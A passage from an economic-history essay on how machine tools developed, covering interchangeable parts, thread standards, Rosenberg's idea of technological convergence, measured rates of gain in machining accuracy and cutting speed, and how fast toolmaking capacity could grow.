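The Army had a stronger motive after the War of 1812, in which it lost large numbers of muskets that spare parts could have saved. In 1819 it ordered a thousand rifles from John Hall, a gunmaker from Maine, and paid him to develop the machinery at its armory in Harpers Ferry, Virginia. Brand's *Digression 1* gives the details. An ordinary lock would work if its parts were within about a fifth of a millimetre of the right size, but Hall needed a fiftieth. He used three sets of 63 gauges. The workmen had one set and the inspectors another, and when the two disagreed, both checked against a master set that nobody used for daily work. The master set prevented the slow drift caused by wear and by copying each new gauge from the last.

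Hall built heavy all-metal machines that stopped by themselves at the end of a cut, so a boy could mind three or four of them. He employed as many mechanics to maintain the machines as operators to run them. Three examiners spent three weeks at his works in 1826 and reported that he had achieved a uniformity gunmakers considered almost impossible. Their report came seven years after Hall's contract and forty-one after Jefferson's visit to Vincennes. During those seven years, Thomas Blanchard, at the Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, invented a lathe that copied the irregular shape of a wooden gunstock from an iron pattern. He added a line of 14 machines for shaping the stock to receive the metal parts, and 17 men could then do the work of 75.

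Economists have often explained the American lead by high wages, cheap natural resources and a large market for similar goods. In *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America*, Trebat thinks the War Department mattered more. He cites estimates that British manufacturing still used more machinery per worker than American manufacturing in 1860, and notes that most of the basic machines existed by 1850, before America had a mass market. The timing is good evidence of where the machines came from, but it is less helpful in explaining why private firms adopted them. Trebat acknowledges that makers of consumer goods adopted them more fully once their markets had grown.

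The Army also made its methods easy to copy. It spent more than two million dollars on uniformity over forty years, and it insisted that contractors be allowed to use the armories' inventions without paying royalties. Visitors could make drawings and borrow patterns.

### Sewing machines, bicycles and cars

Private firms often adopted this system's machinery without its interchangeable parts. Samuel Colt filled his revolver factory in Connecticut with 400 specialised machines, but anyone who broke a part still had to visit a gunsmith. Wheeler & Wilson, which made sewing machines, hired a former Colt mechanic and developed a factory that made truly interchangeable parts. It produced 25,000 machines in 1860, about twice as many as Singer, which built its machines by hand. Singer overtook it in the 1870s through advertising, hire purchase and lessons for customers, and was still fitting parts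 by hand when it was the world's leading sewing machine maker.

Bicycle makers brought interchangeability to maturity in the 1890s, when Americans were buying over a million bicycles a year. Henry Ford then applied interchangeability to cars. His inspectors checked parts with gauges, and the factory checked those gauges against masters, much as Hall had done. Ford's masters, however, were accurate to two millionths of an inch. The factory set its gauges with steel blocks designed by the Swedish machinist Carl Edvard Johansson. Blocks from a set of 103 could be combined to make 20,000 different lengths.

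Thirty-four years passed between the examiners' report on Hall and Wheeler & Wilson's output of 1860, and the bicycle boom came another thirty or more years later. Lienhard, an engineer who broadcasts on the history of invention, describes the route to Ford's assembly line of 1913 as a hundred-year effort, though it took 128 years counting from Blanc's dungeon demonstration in 1785.

### Standard threads and catalogue machines

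Bolts presented a similar problem on a smaller scale. Maudslay's change wheels let a workshop cut any thread it chose, and threads varied widely among British workshops. In 1841 Whitworth proposed a common standard, based on bolts he had collected from workshops across the country. It fixed the number of threads per inch for each diameter and set the angle between the sides of the thread at 55 degrees. William Sellers, a toolmaker in Philadelphia, proposed an American standard in 1864. He chose 60 degrees, with flat crests where Whitworth's were rounded, because ordinary machinists could cut and check that shape more easily.

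A repair shop that services machines from ten makers, each with its own threads in ten sizes, needs a hundred different taps (the tools that cut threads inside holes). If the makers all follow one standard, the shop needs ten. Standardization also let manufacturers buy bolts from a specialist instead of making them, and the specialist, with many customers for the same bolt, could afford automatic machines to produce it.

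Standards also made change harder, because factories that had stocked parts with one thread were slow to accept another. A half-inch bolt had 12 threads to the inch under Whitworth's system and 13 under Sellers's, so nuts made for one did not fit the other. Britain, Canada and the United States did not agree on a common thread until 1948.

Machine tools were also becoming standard goods. In 1820, a factory owner who wanted a special machine usually had to design it or find a mechanic who would. By 1868, a factory owner could choose from 29 pages of machine tools in a Brown & Sharpe catalogue. These machines had often been designed to solve one customer's problem, and later customers could buy the same solution. Thomson quotes an English observer who said in 1900 that American catalogues gave enough information for any builder to make the machine, while English firms tried to hide such details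 from their rivals.

Some German builders copied American machines. Richter's *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* describes a firm in Chemnitz, Saxony, that copied a Brown & Sharpe milling machine and even the catalogue pictures. An American editor who toured another German works found machines from several American cities, each with the maker's name chipped off and painted over. At first, copying only produced more of the same machines, but the Germans often went on to adapt them, and by about 1910 their industry was a serious competitor.

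### Rosenberg's argument

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave the standard explanation of how improvements spread between industries. He began from the fact that industries with very different products may do very similar work. Makers of revolvers and makers of bicycles, for example, both have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal parts, and both have trouble with friction, wear, vibration and heat. As more industries came to work in metal, more of them relied on the same few operations. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*.

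Convergence made it worthwhile for firms to specialise in machine tools. In the 1830s American textile works built their own machinery and sometimes locomotives. No single trade bought enough lathes to support a specialist lathe maker, and heavy machines were expensive to move, so each machine shop made many kinds of machine for nearby customers. Railways cut the cost of transport after about 1840, and a firm could then sell one type of machine to many trades across the country.

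A toolmaker that served several industries learned from all of them. When it solved a difficult problem for an armory, it could then offer the solution to a sewing machine maker who needed to perform the same operation and would otherwise have started from nothing. Each new industry began with the tools that earlier industries had paid for, then brought new problems. Bicycles, for example, needed ball bearings that were hard, perfectly round and all the same size. Only grinding could produce them, so bicycle makers created a demand for precise grinding machines shortly before car makers needed them. Older industries also adopted solutions from newer ones. Toolmakers had developed new turret lathes, which carry several cutting tools on a revolving holder, to form the hubs of bicycle wheels, and locomotive builders adopted them for crankpins.

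Solving one problem often revealed another. The Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that its cutters failed long before its machines reached full power, so it had to redesign the cutters.

Patents give the argument some support. Thomson studied 773 American patents for metalworking lathes and traced the likely use of about half. Firms that sold machine tools received 26 per cent of the traced patents in 1846–65 and 69 per cent in 1910–21, so specialists came to dominate invention. The four leading toolmaking states had 29 per cent of the country's machinery workers in the early twentieth century, but inventors there received 44 per cent of all the lathe patents. If demand for machinery were all that mattered, the two shares should have been closer. But toolmakers were never the only source of invention. Over the whole period, 42 per cent of the traced patents belonged to firms that used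 the lathes to make something else, and important changes such as electric drive came from outside the trade.

Workers also carried knowledge between firms, so it is hard to tell how much spread through the machines themselves. Thomson followed 106 prominent Brown & Sharpe workers and found that almost 70 per cent left for other firms, including many who started their own. A sewing machine factory that bought a milling machine from an armory's supplier may also have hired the armory's foreman.

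### Brown's universal milling machine

A milling machine shapes metal by feeding it against a rotating cutter with many teeth. Gun factories had used simple milling machines for decades by the American Civil War, when Frederick Howe ran the Providence Tool Company's armory. Howe noticed that workers were still making twist drills, which have spiral grooves to carry away chips, by hand. He asked Joseph Brown of Brown & Sharpe, also in Providence, to find a way to cut the grooves by machine.

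Brown designed the machine in 1861–62. It held the blank drill on a spindle and geared the spindle to the screw that moved the table, so that the blank turned as it advanced and the cutter left a spiral groove. The arrangement was close to that of Maudslay's lathe, with a rotating cutter in place of the fixed tool. The operator also had to swing the table round until the cutter lined up with the groove. If the drill has diameter *D* and the groove makes one full turn in a length *L*, the angle *θ* is given by

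tan *θ* = π*D*/*L*.

For a half-inch drill whose groove turns once in three inches, this angle is about 28 degrees. Changing the gears changed the spiral. The operator could also make gear wheels by turning the blank through equal steps between cuts. He could cut the teeth of milling cutters too, so the machine helped make tools for machines of its own kind.

The universal milling machine was versatile enough to be used for much more than drills. Brown & Sharpe made sewing machines as well as machine tools, and it used its inventions in its own works while selling them to others. By the mid-1860s, Sellers and another large Philadelphia toolmaker, William Bement, had each bought universal milling machines, so a device invented for an armory was being used to build machine tools. Brown & Sharpe's 1868 catalogue listed 68 testimonials and references for the machine. According to Brand, it was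 well suited to making bicycle gears and chains in the 1890s.

Car makers later asked for stronger and more automatic milling machines. Toolmakers, in turn, could borrow a large stock of proven mechanisms from cars, according to a machine tool designer whom Rosenberg cites. People also moved between industries. Henry Leland ran Brown & Sharpe's sewing machine department, where he persuaded Brown to design a universal grinding machine, and later became president of the Cadillac car company.

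The first customer had only wanted cheaper drills, a need Brown would not have discovered by building more milling machines. Learning about such needs is the main advantage of a feedback loop that runs through customers. But relying on customers is also a reason to be careful about claims of speed, since toolmakers had to wait for an industry with a suitable problem to appear. As with Whitworth's plates, there seem to be no records that would settle whether the milling machine passes Sunehag's test.

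### The comparison with information technology

Rosenberg's explanation depends on toolmakers and their customers understanding each other. A gunmaker could state his requirements as a shape, a size and a permitted error, and the toolmaker knew how to work from them. In *Technological change in ICT* (2019), the economist Timothy Bresnahan finds that the argument carries over quite well to computers, software and communications in markets where the main customer is also a technologist. In those markets, as with machine tools, one can follow the problem and its solution on what Rosenberg called a "purely technological level".

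It works much less well in commercial markets, where information technology has created most of its value. A computer maker buying a chip can specify its speed and power consumption. A retailer that wants to reorganise its ordering with new software has to combine knowledge of computing and of its own trade, and the software supplier may know only computing. What the retailer learns may also be of little use to a hospital. Bresnahan finds that this boundary between technical and commercial knowledge changes where knowledge accumulates, how the supplying industry is organised, and how widely firms share their advances.

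Singer was an earlier, similar case. Its competitors could buy the same milling machines from Brown & Sharpe, but Singer's advantage over Wheeler & Wilson came from things that toolmakers didn't sell.

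## How fast did machine tools improve?

Gunmakers and bicycle makers kept bringing toolmakers new problems, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how fast machine tools improved. Calculating a rate requires a quality that people measured over a long period. Machine tools have two such qualities, their accuracy and the speed at which they can cut metal, and neither depends on how many machines there were.

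### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi charted the accuracy machining could achieve from 1900 on. Each division on the vertical scale is a tenth of the one above it, so an error that shrinks by the same percentage every year follows a straight line. The chart has one curve for each of three classes of machining. According to Production Machining's *Where Are You on Taniguchi's Chart?* (2009), "normal" machining covers lathes, milling machines and ordinary grinders. "Precision" machining includes diamond lathes and jig borers, which drill holes in exact positions. "Ultra-precision" machining includes the finest polishing and ion beams that remove a few atoms at a time.

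Everything on the chart after 1983 is a forecast, including its figures for 2020. Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa (2019), in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision*, read these as 0.2 micrometres for normal machining, 5 nanometres for precision and 0.3 nanometres for ultra-precision. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, or about 1/25,000 of an inch, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre.) The magazine *Production Machining* gave 0.1 micrometres for normal machining and just under 1 nanometre for precision. Readings can easily differ this much on a chart that runs from 100 micrometres down to 0.3 nanometres. The magazine's figures for 2009, including a little better than 1 micrometre for normal machining, also came from the curves, so they are not measurements.

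Real workshops were much less accurate than the curve for normal machining shows. *Advancing Cutting Technology*, a 2003 survey by Byrne, Dornfeld and Denkena, gives the accuracy of computer-controlled lathes and milling machines as 10 to 100 micrometres. *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* (Uhlmann, Polte and colleagues, 2026) still places even high-precision machining above 1 micrometre.

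The precision curve is harder to check because the names of the classes have changed. Taniguchi's precision class includes diamond lathes, which Uhlmann and colleagues count as ultra-precision. Zhang and colleagues report that diamond cutting can bring the error in a part's shape below 100 nanometres, which is still far from 5 nanometres. Byrne and colleagues say that the best machines can position a tool to about 1 nanometre, but heat, vibration and tool wear add further error to the finished part.

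Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judge Taniguchi's forecasts very close to the state of the art, especially for ultra-precision. Their best examples are the 8.2-metre main mirror of Japan's Subaru telescope, which has a typical error of 14 nanometres, and lenses for the machines that print computer chips, which must be accurate to about 2 nanometres. To reach such accuracy, makers grind the glass roughly to shape, then repeatedly measure it and polish down the high places, much as Whitworth did with his plates. Taniguchi's lowest curve, for ultra-precision, therefore matched practice best where makers had stopped relying on cutting.

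### From Maudslay's lathe to 2020

The Henry Ford, which owns Maudslay's large lathe from about 1800, gives its accuracy as several thousandths of an inch. Taking "several" as three makes 76 micrometres. If ordinary machining had reached Taniguchi's 0.2 micrometres in 2020, the error would have shrunk about 380 times in 220 years. The time for each halving would be

220 / log₂(76 / 0.2) ≈ 220 / 8.6 ≈ 26 years.

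This is a fall of 2.7 per cent a year, but the end point is a forecast that ordinary machines did not meet. If the end point is instead the 10 micrometres that Byrne and colleagues report for the better machines in 2003, the error shrank by a factor of less than eight in 203 years, halving about every 69 years.

The starting point is also uncertain. Isegoria gives the tolerance of Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe as one ten-thousandth of an inch, or 2.5 micrometres. If that were right, his lathe in 1800 would have been more accurate than ordinary machines in 2003. Such accuracy is hard to believe for routine work, since his own bench micrometer measured only to a thousandth of an inch. Even with the museum's figure, the calculation compares one of the best lathes of 1800 with ordinary machines two centuries later, so it understates the rate of improvement.

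For precision machining, a fair place to start is Ramsden's second dividing engine of 1774, which had a claimed error of about a ten-thousandth of an inch at the rim. Reaching Taniguchi's 5 nanometres in 2020 would be a 500-fold gain, with the error halving every 27 years. Using the 100 nanometres of diamond cutting instead gives a 25-fold gain, with the error halving every 53 years. These figures are rough because a toothed wheel and a diamond-cut mirror are different kinds of object.

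Measuring errors in micrometres also leaves out the size of the part. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is 2.4 metres across, and Zhang and colleagues give its typical error as 8 nanometres, or one part in 300 million. Ramsden's error was about one part in 450,000 of his wheel's diameter, and Wilkinson's cylinders were out by perhaps one part in 500.

### Cutting speed

Cutting metal heats the edge of the tool, which soon softens if it is made of plain carbon steel. For most of the nineteenth century, machinists avoided this by cutting slowly. In 1868 Robert Mushet added tungsten to tool steel, which made it harden as it cooled in air. Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White, who worked at Bethlehem Steel from 1894 to 1898 according to *Cutting Data for Turning of Steel*, created high-speed steel by finding a heat treatment that kept such steels hard even when the edge glowed red.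 In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) reported that when tools of the same shape took the same cut in the same metal, the best carbon steel could cut at 12 feet a minute and the best air-hardening steel at 60.

Taylor had begun by studying how to use the tools a workshop already had. In 1880 he became foreman of the machine shop at Midvale Steel, where each machinist ground his own tools and chose his own speeds. Taylor suspected they were doing less than half the work they could, but he had no data to advise them with. He asked for six months to run experiments, which eventually continued for 26 years. To control the speed of a single test machine, he had to vary the speed of the engine that drove the entire shop, which inconvenienced everyone for over two years. *An Interpretive Review of 20th Century US Machining and Grinding Research* (Merchant and Moehring, 2003) reports that the experiments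 eventually raised the productivity of Midvale's machines by 200 to 300 per cent.

The next large step was cemented carbide, which Karl Schröter of the German light bulb maker Osram patented in 1923. It consists of hard grains of tungsten carbide held together by a softer metal. Schröter wanted it for dies, but as a cutting tool it could cut steel at up to 150 metres (about 490 feet) a minute, almost four times the speed of high-speed steel, according to figures from the toolmaker Sandvik Coromant in the American Ceramic Society's *100 years of cemented carbide*. In 1969 Sandvik Coromant began selling carbide with a thin ceramic coating, which increased cutting speed by as much as 50 per cent.

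These top speeds need some care, because any tool can cut faster if its owner is willing to wear it out. At the US National Bureau of Standards, Digges, in *Cutting Tests with Cemented Tungsten Carbide Lathe Tools* (1930), took heavy, dry cuts in a strong nickel steel. His carbide tools lasted 156 minutes on average at 90 feet a minute, but only 9 minutes at 160. If *V* is the speed in feet per minute and *T* is the life of the tool in minutes, his results fitted

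*V* × *T*^(1/5) = 255.

Doubling the speed therefore divides the tool's life by 2⁵, or 32. Taylor had found a law of the same form for high-speed steel. A better tool material raises the number on the right, so the owner can run the tool faster or make it last longer. Cutting speed also depends on the depth of the cut and the hardness of the steel. Handbook figures in Cutting Tool Engineering for coated carbide on low-carbon steel range from 450 feet a minute for deep cuts in the harder grades to 1,025 for shallow cuts in the softest.

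*Manufacturing, Engineering & Technology* (Kalpakjian and Schmid, 2006) shows that new tool materials cut the time to machine a part by a factor of about 100 over a hundred years. The time halved about every 15 years, a fall of 4.5 per cent a year. The three big steps together made machining roughly 30 times faster (5 × 4 × 1.5). The remaining factor of about three presumably came from later materials and from small improvements between the big steps.

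Sometimes the cutting tool limited cutting speed, and sometimes the machine that held it did. High-speed steel could cut faster than most existing lathes could drive it, so builders designed stronger lathes. Carbide could then cut too fast for those lathes as well. Better tools thus led to better machines, but the largest gains in cutting speed came from outside this feedback loop. A steelworks and a lamp company discovered the new materials through research on metals, and more accurate lathes had little to do with the discoveries.

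Faster cutting shortens only part of the machining cycle. For one model workpiece described by Byrne and colleagues, the tool did essential work for only 18 per cent of the cycle. Doubling the cutting speed would have shortened the cycle by 9 per cent, and even an infinitely fast cut could have saved only 18 per cent.

### Numerical control

In the 1950s John Parsons received a patent for a way to control machine tools with numbers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US Air Force demonstrated a milling machine based on his idea, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Tech Timeline* (2005). Motors moved the machine through a list of positions, so a machinist didn't have to turn the wheels by hand, and the machine didn't need an iron pattern like the one in Blanchard's gunstock lathe. The owner could make a different part by changing the list.

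In *Precision in Machining*, a report for the US standards agency, Soons and Yaniv (1995) call most improvements in machining "evolutionary" but credit numerical control with speeding up the trend towards faster cutting, more complicated shapes and greater precision. Numerical control spread slowly. In 1989 only 18 per cent of the lathes and other turning machines in American factories had it, along with 11 per cent of the milling machines. About two thirds of the turning machines were at least ten years old, so the typical machine in use was well behind the best available.

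Computers also made errors easier to correct. Maudslay had needed a lever and a sloping bar to remove one steady error from one screw, whereas a computer can store the error at thousands of points and adjust the tool's path to compensate. *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016) describes a machine that grinds segments of telescope mirror almost a metre and a half across. It takes two finishing cuts, each 50 micrometres deep, and the second corrects for errors in the surface. When engineers measured one segment at 580,000 points, the typical error was under 1 micrometre, and on a later segment it was under 0.6. The grinding took 20 hours.

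### Did the pace change?

The table lists the rates given so far and, for comparison, one more mechanical product, Bosch's antilock braking system. Byrne and colleagues report that the system weighed 6.2 kilograms in 1989 and 1.8 kilograms in 2001.

| What improved | Period | From | To | Years to halve | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, ordinary machining (forecast) | 1800–2020 | 76 µm | 0.2 µm | 26 | 2.7% |
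| Error, ordinary machining (achieved) | 1800–2003 | 76 µm | 10 µm | 69 | 1.0% |
| Error, precision machining (forecast) | 1774–2020 | 2.5 µm | 0.005 µm | 27 | 2.5% |
| Error, precision machining (achieved) | 1774–2019 | 2.5 µm | 0.1 µm | 53 | 1.3% |
| Time to machine a part | about 100 years | 100 | 1 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Weight of antilock brakes | 1989–2001 | 6.2 kg | 1.8 kg | 7 | 9.8% |

The brakes improved fastest, but over only twelve years, and a short period early in a product's life may be a poor guide to its long-term rate of improvement. None of these rates is close to that of computer chips, whose transistor counts have doubled about every two years. Zhang and colleagues report that engineers regard Taniguchi's chart as the Moore's law of machining. The comparison is fair in that both describe steady percentage gains, but even Taniguchi's optimistic forecasts imply a pace more than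 ten times slower than that of chips.

Accuracy may have improved faster after 1900 than before. If ordinary workshops in 1900 were at the top of Taniguchi's scale, with errors of 100 micrometres, then errors halved about every 31 years to reach 10 micrometres by 2003, compared with every 69 years over the whole period since 1800. But those workshops would then have been slightly less accurate than Maudslay's lathe. Much of the apparent speed-up could come from comparing the best machine of one century with ordinary machines of the next.

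Cutting speed, by contrast, shows useful gains throughout but no sign that each one brought the next sooner. High-speed steel multiplied cutting speed by five, and carbide multiplied it by almost four. Coatings came more than forty years after carbide reached the market and increased it by at most 50%.

Even if machining error halved at a steady pace, that would not mean recursive gain in Sunehag's sense. Far more people worked on machining in 2000 than in 1800, so each halving probably took more work than the last.

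### Heat, vibration and atoms

According to Control Engineering's *Ultra-precision nanotechnology*, steel expands by about 12 parts in a million for each degree Celsius, so a one-metre bar grows by 12 micrometres when it warms by one degree. The most precise machines work in air that varies by less than a tenth of a degree, which could still change the bar's length by up to 1.2 micrometres. Keeping the change within the 0.2 micrometres of Taniguchi's forecast would require holding the temperature to within about a sixtieth of a degree. Otherwise the builder must use a material that expands less, or measure the change and correct for it.

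In the 1940s, Swiss makers of jig borers assembled the machines in deep cellars. Automatic machines cut the parts in temperature-controlled rooms with nobody present, because body heat would have distorted the work. The Centre for History and Economics' *The Global History of Machine Tools* adds that seismographs recorded how slight earth tremors affected the machines' accuracy.

Faster cutting makes heating worse. Milling cutters less than a millimetre wide have to spin very quickly, some at more than 200,000 turns a minute. Uhlmann and colleagues explain that friction at these speeds heats the bearings, and the shaft lengthens and pushes the cutter out of position. Pipes that carry the heat away can reduce the problem, but they cost so much that factories rarely use them. Shore remarks that "energy is enemy of precision but the driver of production", and the two series in this section do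 conflict, since a toolmaker can often gain speed by giving up accuracy.

Atoms set a firmer limit, though only for the finest work. An atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across, so the error on Taniguchi's ultra-precision curve could halve perhaps once more after 2020. Mirrors for the newest chip-printing machines already need a surface roughness of 0.05 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom but possible because roughness is averaged over many atoms. Ordinary machining is far from this limit, since an error of 10 micrometres is at least 50,000 atoms wide.

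### Measuring the work

Like Maudslay, today's makers of precise parts can correct only the errors they can detect. Soons and Yaniv report that leaders in manufacturing regarded measurement during machining as the key technology for staying competitive. In American Machinist's *Future of Precision Machining* (2008), the Berkeley engineer David Dornfeld also expected further gains to require more attention to measurement.

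Errors can come from the measuring instrument. Shore attributes part of the error in the first mirror segment to the machine that measured it. After launching Hubble in 1990, NASA discovered that the telescope's mirror was about 2 micrometres too flat at the edge. The makers had polished it precisely, but to the wrong shape, because they had tested it with an incorrectly assembled instrument.

A probe can also damage what it touches. Engineers at Cranfield University cut the inside of a hollow metal chamber for a very accurate thermometer. They knew a scanning probe would mark the surface, so they took their last probe measurement before the final cut, which removed less than 2 micrometres.

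Other quantities are hard to measure because a sensor cannot easily reach them. Diamond tools wear faster when hot, but engineers had no precise way to measure the cutting edge's temperature during cutting. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a diamond tool that serves as its own thermometer. Boron atoms implanted in a narrow track 90 micrometres from the edge make the track conduct electricity, and its resistance changes with temperature. The sensor is accurate to 0.4 degrees. In tests, the edge reached 37 to 42 degrees when cutting metals and 22 to 25 degrees when cutting plastics. Such readings should make it easier to predict when a tool will wear out.

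### What customers would pay for

Ordinary machining probably stayed at 10 micrometres or more because most customers did not need greater accuracy and would not pay for it, so toolmakers had little reason to build ordinary lathes accurate to 0.2 micrometres. Physics and measurement cannot explain it, because diamond lathes were already working a hundred times more finely. Soons and Yaniv mention that engineers commonly believe cost rises almost exponentially with precision. They also cite James Bryan, an advocate of finer work, who listed 19 ways in which closer tolerances save money elsewhere, so some factories may have passed up accuracy that would have saved them money.

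The demand for finer work came from fewer customers. Shore lists defence, astronomy, particle physics and microelectronics among them, and they often wanted speed as well. The Keck telescopes of the 1990s have mirrors of 36 segments, and their makers produced about one segment a month. Europe's Extremely Large Telescope needed about 800 segments, which would have taken 66 years at that rate. The target for the final shaping was therefore one segment a day, according to Shore, each with a typical error of less than 20 nanometres.

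## How fast can machines that make machines multiply?

Machining errors took decades to halve, but the number of machine tools can grow at a different rate. TIME's *Booming Tools* remarks that they "can also reproduce themselves", though they need workers, steel, power and customers to do it. It helps to ignore those needs at first and ask how fast the number of machines could grow if only the machines themselves limited it.

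### A formula for growth

Suppose that toolmakers own machines worth *K* dollars. In a year, these machines turn out new ones worth *a* times their own value. The toolmakers keep a share *s* of the new machines for toolmaking and sell the rest to gunmakers, carmakers and other customers. Meanwhile a fraction *d* of the old stock wears out. The stock gains *saK* and loses *dK*, so it grows at the rate

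*g* = *sa* − *d*.

With steady growth it doubles every 0.69/*g* years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Tax rules offer a rough guide to *d*. According to *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, the American tax authorities assumed that a turret lathe lasted 25 years and a milling machine 20, which implies a loss of 4 or 5 per cent a year. The other values in this table are illustrative.

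| Output per year, *a* | Share returned, *s* | Wear, *d* | Growth, *g* | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | never |
| 1 | 11% | 5% | 6% | 11.6 years |
| 2 | 11% | 5% | 17% | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 95% | 9 months |

In the first row, toolmakers only replace what wears out. In the last row, the stock doubles in nine months, but the toolmakers have nothing to sell. The formula also assumes that workers, materials and floor space grow as fast as the machines.

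### How much did toolmakers buy from one another?

The order books of Brown & Sharpe, the Providence firm behind the universal milling machine, give some idea of *s*. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* (McDougall 1966) identifies the buyer's industry for 13,979 of the 22,478 machine tools the firm had shipped by the end of 1904. Other machine tool makers bought 1,497 of these, or just under 11 per cent. Among the industries it lists, only electrical manufacturers and government arsenals bought more. The toolmakers' share was about a tenth in both 1861–64, when the firm sold a few dozen machines a year, and 1900–04, when it sold nearly two thousand a year. Bullard, a Connecticut firm that made larger machines, sold about 13 per cent of its machines with known buyers to toolmakers.

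These percentages are based on the number of machines, not their prices, so a small grinder counts as much as a large lathe. More than a third of Brown & Sharpe's machines went to agents or to buyers McDougall could not place. Some toolmakers may also have been buying for resale. The records leave out every machine that Brown & Sharpe built for its own works, which shifts the percentages in the opposite direction.

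Homemade machines, which no census counted, are a bigger gap. *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920* (Robertson 1966) describes how a Cincinnati firm would order a lathe or planer from a good maker and then build copies if it needed more. Toolmakers were best placed to make such copies, so the share of machine tools that went back into toolmaking could have been well above 11 per cent.

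Robertson estimates American output of metalworking machinery at about $1 million in 1860 and $32 million in 1890. Output therefore grew by nearly 12 per cent a year, doubling every six years. If *s* was 11 per cent and *d* was 5 per cent, the formula gives this rate when *a* is about 1.5, meaning that a toolmaker's machines produced one and a half times their own value each year. If copying had raised *s* to 20 per cent, an *a* of 0.8 would have been enough. Both values of *a* are plausible, so the machines could have multiplied fast enough to account for the growth, though this does not show that their multiplication determined its rate.

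### Orders set the pace

Output in Robertson's series changes sharply from year to year, whereas it would have changed gradually if the stock of machines had governed it. American production of metalworking machinery fell from $48.9 million in 1907 to $20.4 million in 1908, after a financial panic. Production fell because toolmakers lost orders, not because they lost more than half their lathes. Bullard shipped 444 machines in 1907 and 108 in 1908.

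The rise during the First World War was just as abrupt. Output rose from $48.9 million in 1914 to $145 million in 1915, and only a small part of the increase came from higher prices. For the stock of machines to triple in a year with *s* at 11 per cent, each machine would have had to produce about ten times its own value. The toolmakers must have got most of the increase by running their existing machines for longer hours. In the Depression, the value of shipments fell by 87 per cent between 1929 and 1932, according to FRED's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States*.

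Toolmakers called theirs a "feast or famine" business because their orders depended partly on how fast their customers were growing. Suppose a factory has 100 lathes, replaces five each year, and adds another five because its sales are growing. It orders ten lathes a year. If its sales stop growing, it orders only five, so the toolmaker loses half its business even though the factory is as busy as before.

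Over longer periods, too, Brown & Sharpe's growth followed its customers' growth. The firm took until 1875 to ship its first thousand machines, and more than half of the machines in the records shipped after the start of 1899. McDougall connects the change with the new makers of bicycles, cash registers and electrical equipment. He concludes that demand for light machine tools was fairly small until these firms appeared. Until 1885, Brown & Sharpe earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools.

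### American toolmakers in the Second World War

War temporarily removed the shortage of orders, so wartime output better shows how fast toolmakers could grow. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that American deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, doubling about once a year. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, which uses the trade association's figures, gives $775 million for 1941 and a forecast of $1.5 billion for 1942. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) reports that shipments averaged $100 million a month from April 1942 to June 1943, compared with $100 million a year in 1929–38.

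Much of this came from extra labour. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) for wage earners in the machine tool industry. The last column shows workers multiplied by hours, compared with January 1939.

| January of | Workers | Hours per week | Total hours (1939 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 30,800 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 47,900 | 47.4 | 1.9 |
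| 1941 | 69,600 | 50.4 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | 96,200 | 55.0 | 4.5 |
| 1943 | 122,600 | 52.5 | 5.5 |

The Bureau described the industry as one that made mass production possible for others while being "itself unmechanized". Toolmakers also gave work to subcontractors, whose employees are not in the table. The toolmakers mostly expanded by using their existing plants, since new ones were slow and expensive to build. By the autumn of 1943 the rush was over, and many toolmakers were switching to munitions.

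The number of machine tools in use rose far more slowly than the number made each year. Ristuccia and Tooze report that American metalworking factories had 896,000 at the beginning of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, which is growth of about 11 per cent a year, or a doubling every six and a half years. The existing stock, built up over decades, was already large, and some of the new machines replaced old ones or went abroad. Britain alone took about a fifth of American output in 1940, according to TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Even so, American firms made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years, according to American Machinist.

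Factories meanwhile got much more out of each machine. American metalworking output in 1944 was 4.6 times its 1939 level, with only 1.7 times as many machine tools. Ristuccia and Tooze argue that the American expansion was so dramatic in large part because it started from a ten-year depression. A country already running its machines day and night could not have repeated this expansion.

Most toolmakers resisted pressure to expand in 1940 and preferred to ration machines among their customers. They had some reason to be cautious. After the war, the government sold 300,000 surplus machine tools at 15 cents on the dollar, as TIME's *The Key to Rearmament* recounts, and machine tool production slumped for five years.

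When orders rose again during the Korean War, toolmakers were short of experienced workers. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland firm, hired nearly a thousand people in the second half of 1950 but had only 600 experienced workers to train them. The company told the Senate committee that its overall efficiency fell from 90 to 57. The machines had also become harder to make. Bullard's vertical turret lathe had about 300 parts in the Second World War and about 850 in 1952. An improved machine can therefore take longer to build than the one it replaces.

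### Feldman, Mahalanobis and the choice of *s*

Toolmakers must choose between delivering more tools now and expanding so they can deliver more later. TIME noted during the Korean War that the industry had to make its own tools before it could make them for anyone else. If two toolmaking industries start with equal stocks, with *a* equal to 1 and *d* to 5 per cent, and one returns 11 per cent of its output to toolmaking while the other returns half, the second initially delivers 44 per cent less to its customers. But it grows faster, and its yearly deliveries overtake the first's after about eighteen months. Its total deliveries take about two years and eight months to catch up, so a country that needs guns next year should choose the first industry's approach.

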